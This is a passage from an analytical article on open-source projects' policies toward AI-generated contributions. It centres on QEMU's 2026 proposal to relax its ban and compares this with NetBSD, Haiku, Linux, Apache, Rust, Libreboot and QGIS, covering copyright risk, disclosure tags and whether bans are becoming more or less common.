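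Some rules avoid the problem by relying on facts that anyone can check. Godot's *Contribution policy 2026* announced that people with three or fewer merged pull requests would need a maintainer's permission before submitting a new feature or a major code reorganisation. A maintainer can look up that number in seconds. But the limit doesn't address copyright, so it could replace OBS Studio's rule more easily than NetBSD's.

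### AI-assisted code from other projects

Even if a project enforced its ban on every contributor, it could still import generated code from other projects. NetBSD and Haiku both import large amounts of code and cannot control how other projects write it. NetBSD's source tree includes the LLVM compiler, whose developers accept generated code that the contributor has reviewed and understood. Haiku uses network drivers from FreeBSD.

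Neither NetBSD nor Haiku is known to have said how its rules apply to such imports. NetBSD's rule, quoted in full in *NetBSD Commit Guidelines ban LLM* (2024), has no exception for them. Read literally, the rule requires a developer who commits a new LLVM release containing generated code to get core's written approval and to ask LLVM's contributors whether they copied anything. Asking them all is impossible because there are so many, so NetBSD has to trust the other project's licence notices for large imports.

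An OSNews commenter, who wrote as a member of NetBSD, explained that the project requires code to be clearly licensed and would refuse a snippet pasted from Stack Overflow. LLVM is clearly licensed in that sense. But if ChatGPT wrote part of it, NetBSD can't learn that part's origin from the licence notice, any more than it could from a notice on a contributor's own ChatGPT patch. LLVM's developers have at least reviewed the code and would probably replace a copied passage once somebody found it, but the part's origin would still be uncertain, which is the reason NetBSD gives for refusing the contributor's patch.

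Haiku's gap could be harder to close, because imported drivers run inside its kernel. A participant in the debate on Haiku's forum, who expected Haiku's effort to fail, predicted that the developer waddlesplash would spend a lot of time weeding LLM-written commits out of FreeBSD's network drivers. A poster on FreeBSD's forum knew of no AI-generated code in FreeBSD at the time, although people there were using AI to review code and look for bugs. If such code arrives, Haiku can identify it reliably only if FreeBSD's developers record their use of AI in the commit messages. A detector would wrongly flag about 100 of every 10,000 handwritten files.

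OpenBSD, which is related to NetBSD, has already had a dispute over LLM-generated code. OSNews' *OpenBSD and slopcode raindrop to a torrent* quotes a user, Morgan, who complained that an LLM-generated patch to tmux, a program for managing several terminal sessions, had entered OpenBSD's base system. Nearly six weeks later, OpenBSD's lead developers had not said whether they found this acceptable. NetBSD ships tmux too, so a change to tmux can reach NetBSD without anyone submitting it to NetBSD as a patch.

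A project that wanted to keep such code out could stay on an old release, but it would then have to fix security flaws itself. It could also maintain its own version, but maintaining a compiler would be far more work than NetBSD's volunteers could handle. OSNews, which strongly opposes AI-generated code, considers it reasonable, "if deeply unsatisfying", for Linux distributions to avoid AI in their own work while accepting that they don't control the thousands of components they ship.

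## Why did QEMU developers propose to relax their ban, and which way are other projects moving?

On 24 May 2026, Michael Tsirkin, who had asked for a softer rule the year before, started a long discussion among QEMU's developers about whether to keep their ban. On 28 May, Bonzini (2026) proposed replacing the ban in *docs/devel* with a list of permitted uses, taking most of the reasoning from an email by Kevin Wolf. Bonzini sent a second version the next day.

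It is unclear whether QEMU adopted the change. Linuxiac's *QEMU May Relax Its Ban on AI-Generated Contributions* reported it as a proposal, and there is no known announcement of a decision. Both versions of the proposal would have renamed the policy page "Code provenance and AI usage", but QEMU's online documentation still had the old title in August 2026. The project had therefore probably not merged either version by then, although published documentation can lag behind the source, and the developers could have merged the change without the new title. In September Bennée invited people who find bugs with an LLM to send patches too, without mentioning a ban or the limits that Bonzini had proposed. The 2025 ban is QEMU's last known rule, so anyone with an LLM-written fix should read the current policy before sending it.

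### Why Bonzini wanted to relax the ban

Bonzini argues that a blanket ban was easy to maintain while LLM output was rarely usable, but better tools have made it harder to justify. He doesn't think the legal question is settled. In the second version he writes that the law seems to be moving towards treating LLM output as something nobody owns, but that an LLM may still reproduce somebody's code by accident. He thinks the balance of risk has changed. Projects that accept AI-assisted code have not run into serious legal trouble so far, and organisations such as Red Hat have judged the risk acceptable.

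He concedes that QEMU's volunteers lack Red Hat's legal backing. The lack of legal trouble so far is also weak evidence, because coding agents have been widely used for only a short time and QEMU keeps some of its code for decades.

Bonzini therefore tries to limit the damage a mistake could do. He would allow AI where copied material would be easy to remove and unlikely to spread, but not in core code unless a maintainer agrees beforehand. Developers could delete a copied test years later and the emulator would still work, whereas much of QEMU may depend on a copied function in the code that manages a virtual machine's memory.

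This does not answer the objection behind the 2025 ban, since contributors still can't find out whether an LLM copied the code they sign off. Bonzini's draft removes the passage that says it is unclear whether anyone can comply with the DCO, and just repeats that contributors must. In effect, QEMU would accept that a few sign-offs may be false, as long as the damage stays small.

The draft also cites maintainers' exhaustion, a reason the 2025 policy left out. Bonzini points to the steep rise in security reports and argues that reviewers can no longer assume contributors have thought through every line of a patch. Berrangé had wanted to keep this subject out of the AI policy. Bonzini's limits would also reduce reviewers' work, because small changes are quick to read as well as easy to remove.

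### Three patches under the draft

The second version allows contributors to use AI for:

- mechanical changes, although a predictable tool is better if one can do the job;
- bug fixes of up to 20 lines, not counting tests, which the contributor must understand and be able to explain;
- documentation and code comments, with close human oversight and strict checking of technical details;
- tests, provided the contributor confirms that they exercise the intended behaviour.

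Documentation was missing from this list in the first version, although Bonzini had mentioned it in the accompanying message. Philippe Mathieu-Daudé, who had wanted to use an LLM to help with documentation in 2025, noticed the omission.

For anything else, contributors would have to contact the maintainer first. The maintainer and the community could treat the work as an experiment, with no obligation to accept it. The table shows how the draft would apply to three hypothetical patches written with an LLM. QEMU's 2025 policy, read literally, excludes all three.

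| Patch | Does the draft allow it? | How the contributor would label it |
|---|---|---|
| Moves a field from one data structure to another and updates 300 lines that use it | Yes, as a mechanical change | AI-used-for: code (refactoring) |
| Adds a missing length check to an emulated network card in 12 lines, with a 60-line test | Yes, as a small fix with a test | AI-used-for: code, tests |
| Adds a 150-line model of a temperature sensor | Only if the maintainer agrees beforehand | AI-used-for: code |

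For the moved field, the contributor should preferably use a tool such as Coccinelle. Someone who doesn't know how may ask an LLM for help, and Bonzini meant this to include having it write a script. Zoltan Balaton suggested naming Coccinelle and the text-editing tool sed in the policy so that newcomers would know what to ask for. Tsirkin objected that people who know neither tool would run generated scripts they can't read, and the maintainer would be the first person to read them. In September 2025 Berrangé had recommended LLM-written Coccinelle scripts because reviewers could check them. A script is shorter than 300 changed lines, but it saves work only for a reviewer who knows Coccinelle well.

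The length check is well within the limit, but the contributor also has to confirm that the test fails without the fix and passes for the right reason. A generated test might send a packet that the emulated card rejects for some other fault before reaching the length check, in which case the test would pass with or without the fix.

If the fix needed 24 lines, the contributor would have to ask the maintainer first. The draft has no rule against splitting the fix into two 12-line patches, though a reviewer would probably notice.

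The temperature sensor shows that the size limit doesn't quite match the reason for it. Hardly anything else in QEMU would depend on the sensor's code, so if it turned out to be copied, the project could delete the file and affect only the people who emulate that server board. A 15-line fix to the virtual memory code would be allowed, although other developers might build on it for years. Line counts are a better guide to how much work a patch takes to review than to how hard it is to undo. But newcomers can easily apply a line limit without having to work out which code is core.

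### A maintainer's discretion

Peter Maydell, who had opposed exceptions in 2025, said most of Bonzini's reasoning made sense to him, but he objected to letting individual maintainers approve AI-generated work outside the permitted categories. If the limits existed only to protect maintainers from extra review, Maydell argued, a maintainer could reasonably choose to take it on. But if QEMU wanted to limit how much code it might have to remove, the limit should apply to the whole project, because one maintainer's decision could create a problem for everyone who later builds on the code.

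Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might judge some code to be so specific to QEMU and so fully determined by its purpose that an LLM had practically no chance of copying it from elsewhere.

Bonzini gave two examples of changes he would want to accept. QEMU developers sometimes write code for a new Linux kernel feature while kernel developers are still reviewing the feature. When the kernel code changes, an LLM could adjust QEMU's code to match. The adjustments might not be entirely mechanical, and keeping them in separate commits would make little sense, but a human would have designed the code. His other example was procedural macros, which are Rust programs that generate code. Parts of them are routine and closely follow rules that a person has already written. He would not reject a macro if the contributor wrote its specification first and then had an LLM produce a skeleton from it.

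These examples support some flexibility, but they don't fully answer Maydell. Tsirkin's reply concerns how likely copying is, whereas Maydell was asking what happens if it occurs anyway. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Bonzini's own message, where he writes that attentiveness and oversight are not a practical way to deal with accidental copying. It is easier to judge beforehand that a task is specific to QEMU than to recognise a copied passage in finished code, but maintainers could still be wrong. QEMU could have answered the objection by listing Bonzini's two cases as exceptions for the whole project. Bonzini had considered that for macros and decided against it, because some macros, or parts of them, are not routine.

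### Documentation and the record of intent

Maydell was least enthusiastic about letting LLMs write documentation. He pointed out that generated code at least has to compile and pass tests, but only a human reader can catch a mistake in documentation. Comments and documentation should also record what the developers intended, and an LLM that writes them from the code can only describe what the code does.

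Suppose the temperature sensor's alarm should switch off when a program reads the status register, but the code leaves it on. A developer who knows the chip would document the correct behaviour, and somebody might later notice that the code doesn't match. An LLM working only from the code may document that the alarm stays on. The next developer to compare the code with the documentation would find no contradiction, and the bug would look like intended behaviour.

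Tsirkin, by contrast, was very enthusiastic about using AI to improve the English in QEMU's comments and documentation, and called it extremely helpful to non-native speakers. Maydell had no objection to contributors writing a text and having an LLM correct the grammar, or writing it in their own language and having an LLM translate it. He did object to asking an LLM to draft documentation from scratch.

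Bonzini agreed with both of Maydell's observations. He had given Mathieu-Daudé's unedited documentation experiment a "rather scathing" review, and thought LLMs did not understand the design that should determine a document's structure. But he saw some uses worth exploring, such as adding knowledge from QEMU's tests to its documentation. He also wanted every function in QEMU's Rust code to have a comment, and found that an LLM could usually write good comments if a person had first described the whole file.

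Maydell's distinction would make a better rule than the draft's. Contributors know whether they wrote the first version of a text, and requiring them to write it would preserve the record of what they intended.

The developers also disagreed about commit messages. Balaton thought making people write them without AI might force them to read their own patches, though he admitted some would ignore the rule. Bennée wanted to forbid AI-written commit messages because explaining a change shows that its author understands it. Bonzini left out such a ban because he didn't want to discourage people from having their messages copy-edited. Tsirkin suggested saying that contributors may ask an AI tool to correct their spelling and grammar but not to write the text.

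Despite these disagreements, Tsirkin and Mathieu-Daudé approved the first version of the draft, and Bennée approved the second subject to small changes. Bennée works for Linaro, a company that develops software for Arm processors, so support for a change was not limited to Red Hat. Berrangé, who wrote the original ban, had not commented on either version by 30 May.

Bennée was already preparing for a new policy. On 29 May, *AI policy update, AGENTS.md and associated skills* (Bennée, 2026) combined Bonzini's patch with instructions for coding agents on how to build, test and review QEMU and sort its bug reports. Bennée thought QEMU might want the full set if it was relaxing its policy, and offered to split off parts depending on the response. Bennée had shortened the instructions into a "caveman" style to save money, because users pay for every token an agent reads. Haiku, by contrast, uses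 its own AGENTS.md file to tell agents not to write code for the project.

### What a disclosure tag should record

Under Bonzini's draft, contributors would add an "AI-used-for" line above their sign-off whenever AI tools "produce or substantively shape" a patch. The line would list one or more of code, tests, docs and research, with an optional explanation. The requirement would not cover autocompletion or asking an LLM to check a patch before sending it. Contributors could include their prompts if these helped reviewers. A precise instruction to move a certain field would be useful, but "write testcases for the new functions" would not.

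Tsirkin asked why the list included research, which the policy doesn't restrict. Bonzini answered that a record might still help somebody trace where a change came from, and that research could include running a script that an LLM had written.

Many projects use the label "Assisted-by" instead. In the first version, Bonzini gave two reasons for using a less common label. It would tell reviewers more about how the contributor used AI, and it would show whether the contributor had read the policy, since an agent or a careless contributor would probably add the common one. In the second version, he gave only the first reason.

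Other projects and authors have chosen to record different things:

| Scheme | What contributors record |
|---|---|
| QEMU's draft | What they used AI for, but not which tool |
| Linux kernel | The agent and the version of its model, in an "Assisted-by" line |
| Apache Software Foundation | Whether AI assisted with the work or led it |
| *Documenting AI-generated code commits* | The tool, model, task and prompts, and possibly the model's reasoning |
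| *Human Responsible* | Nothing, because the policy forbids notes about AI |

The Linux kernel's developers also forbid agents to add "Signed-off-by" lines, because only a person can certify the DCO. The Apache Software Foundation (ASF), which supports several hundred open-source projects, recommends "Assisted-by" for work that a person led and "Generated-by" for work that AI led, because it is hard to determine later which of them led. It also warns that agents routinely separate licence notices from the code they cover, for instance when moving a function into a new file. Recipients of the code then can't tell that there was a notice to check. The ASF concedes that its rules can ensure that a named person's approval is recorded, but not that the person thinks before approving.

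*Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026) proposes the most detailed record, with separate lines for each prompt. It lets developers leave out whatever is unavailable and prioritizes consistency within a project over completeness.

A record of AI use helps most when something goes wrong. If a model were found to have reproduced a manufacturer's driver code in several projects, Linux developers could search their history for that model and check only the commits that name it. QEMU's developers would have to check every commit marked "AI-used-for: code", because contributors wouldn't have to name the model under Bonzini's draft. The draft would still be much better than no record, which is what a ban produces if contributors hide their use of AI. But the label would not cover code that an LLM copies through autocompletion.

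AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026), a template that any project can adopt, takes the opposite view of disclosure. It tells contributors that nobody will ask what tools they use on their own computers, but they must write their own messages, explain their code line by line, and leave out any note about AI. This avoids Bevy's problem of punishing people for disclosure. Maintainers may still close a submission if they believe AI generated it, so honest contributors could face unfounded suspicion. The template might suit a project that, like OBS Studio, worries about people who don't understand their code. It would be a poor choice for NetBSD, QEMU or Haiku because it removes information about where the code came from.

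### Projects that have changed their minds

QEMU was among the earlier projects to adopt a ban, but not the first. In April 2024, a month before NetBSD added its rule, the council that governs the Linux distribution Gentoo forbade contributions made with the help of AI tools that process natural language. Its reasons were copyright, quality and ethics. Haiku's developers, by contrast, could not agree on the ethical objections. Gentoo's council said it could revisit the ban if someone made a case for a tool that avoided all three problems. The ban covers only work on Gentoo itself, so Gentoo's developers may still package software that other projects wrote with AI.

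Projects have since moved in both directions:

| Project | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| QEMU | May 2026 | Proposal to replace a ban with limited permission |
| Rust | August 2026 | New policy that allows some AI-generated code |
| QGIS | September 2026 or later | Proposal to replace the existing policy with a ban |
| Libreboot | November 2026 | Replacement of a total ban with a policy of reducing AI use |

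Libreboot, which replaces the built-in software that starts a computer, dropped its total ban on AI-generated code in November, according to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026). The project still discourages such code and aims to reduce its use, but now allows exceptions when necessary. A contributor can therefore argue that a particular piece of generated code is needed.

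The developers of QGIS, a program for making and analysing maps, have discussed tightening their AI policy. After a debate on their mailing list in September 2026, nyalldawson (2026), in *Add QEP428*, proposed changing it to a strict "NOT ALLOWED". If QGIS accepts this, it will be an example of a large project that tightened its policy after trying a less strict one. When Markus Armbruster argued in 2025 that QEMU should start with a strict rule, he expected tightening a policy to be harder than relaxing one.

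Five of the Rust project's teams adopted its conditional policy, but only for the main repository, and Nelson stresses that it is not Rust's official position on LLMs. People were already using LLMs there in ways Nelson considers respectful, such as translating messages into English or finding code for which Rust's error messages are unhelpful. But polished work no longer showed that its author had made an effort or understood it, reviewers were already short of time, and some people merely copied text to and from a chatbot. The project had set up special channels for such cases, which made it less open to newcomers. Nelson's reasons concern people and time, as those of OBS Studio's developers do, and do not include copyright.

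QEMU's draft would bring its policy close to Rust's, since both allow some generated code and require contributors to disclose it. NetBSD's and Haiku's policies would remain closer to Gentoo's, and OBS Studio's is in between.

Some projects go much further than any of the four. On 11 November 2026, Open Source Says No listed 22 projects with bans. One of them, the code collection stb, refuses even bug reports that AI has analysed. Under such a rule, curl would have had to reject Aisle's reports of vulnerabilities. The search engine Meilisearch bans generated code, descriptions and comments, but only in outsiders' contributions, so its own staff may apparently still use AI.

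### Is there a trend?

These cases are too few to show that projects in general are relaxing their rules, and they probably aren't typical. News sites are more likely to report that a project has reversed its ban than that it has kept it. Lists of bans, in contrast, may leave out projects that have dropped theirs.

The number of bans can also grow while bans become less common, so the two measures can support opposite conclusions about where open source is going. If 5 of 10 projects with AI policies ban AI at first, and 20 of 100 do later, the number of bans has quadrupled but their share has fallen from 50% to 20%.

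Surveys give better figures, but mostly for a single point in time. Hora and Robbes found that 22% of policies discouraged AI, while a larger study by Hora and colleagues found at most 16.7%. The two studies examined different sets of policies, classified them differently, and both appeared in 2026, so the difference doesn't show that bans are declining.

The surveys show that written policies became much more common in 2025 and 2026, and that most of them allow AI under conditions. Projects that ban it, such as QEMU, NetBSD and Haiku, are therefore in a minority, but they may always have been. This minority has also become more varied as bans have spread to desktop applications.

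More projects are now deciding on a policy. In September 2026, the developers of KDE, a large collection of desktop software for Linux, were arguing over a proposal for an official AI policy. Petridis (2026) argues in *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want* that other projects have misunderstood the purpose of these policies, which should be to shape social norms. The site AI Contribution Policies offers four ready-made policies, from complete freedom to a complete ban, so a project can now adopt one in minutes, whereas QEMU's developers took nineteen months over theirs. Policies that projects adopt so easily may also be easier to replace, and counting them would be weaker evidence of what maintainers believe.

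To establish a trend, researchers would have to follow the same projects for several years and record every policy change, including unreported ones. They would also have to check what maintainers merge, since a project can keep a written ban but stop enforcing it.
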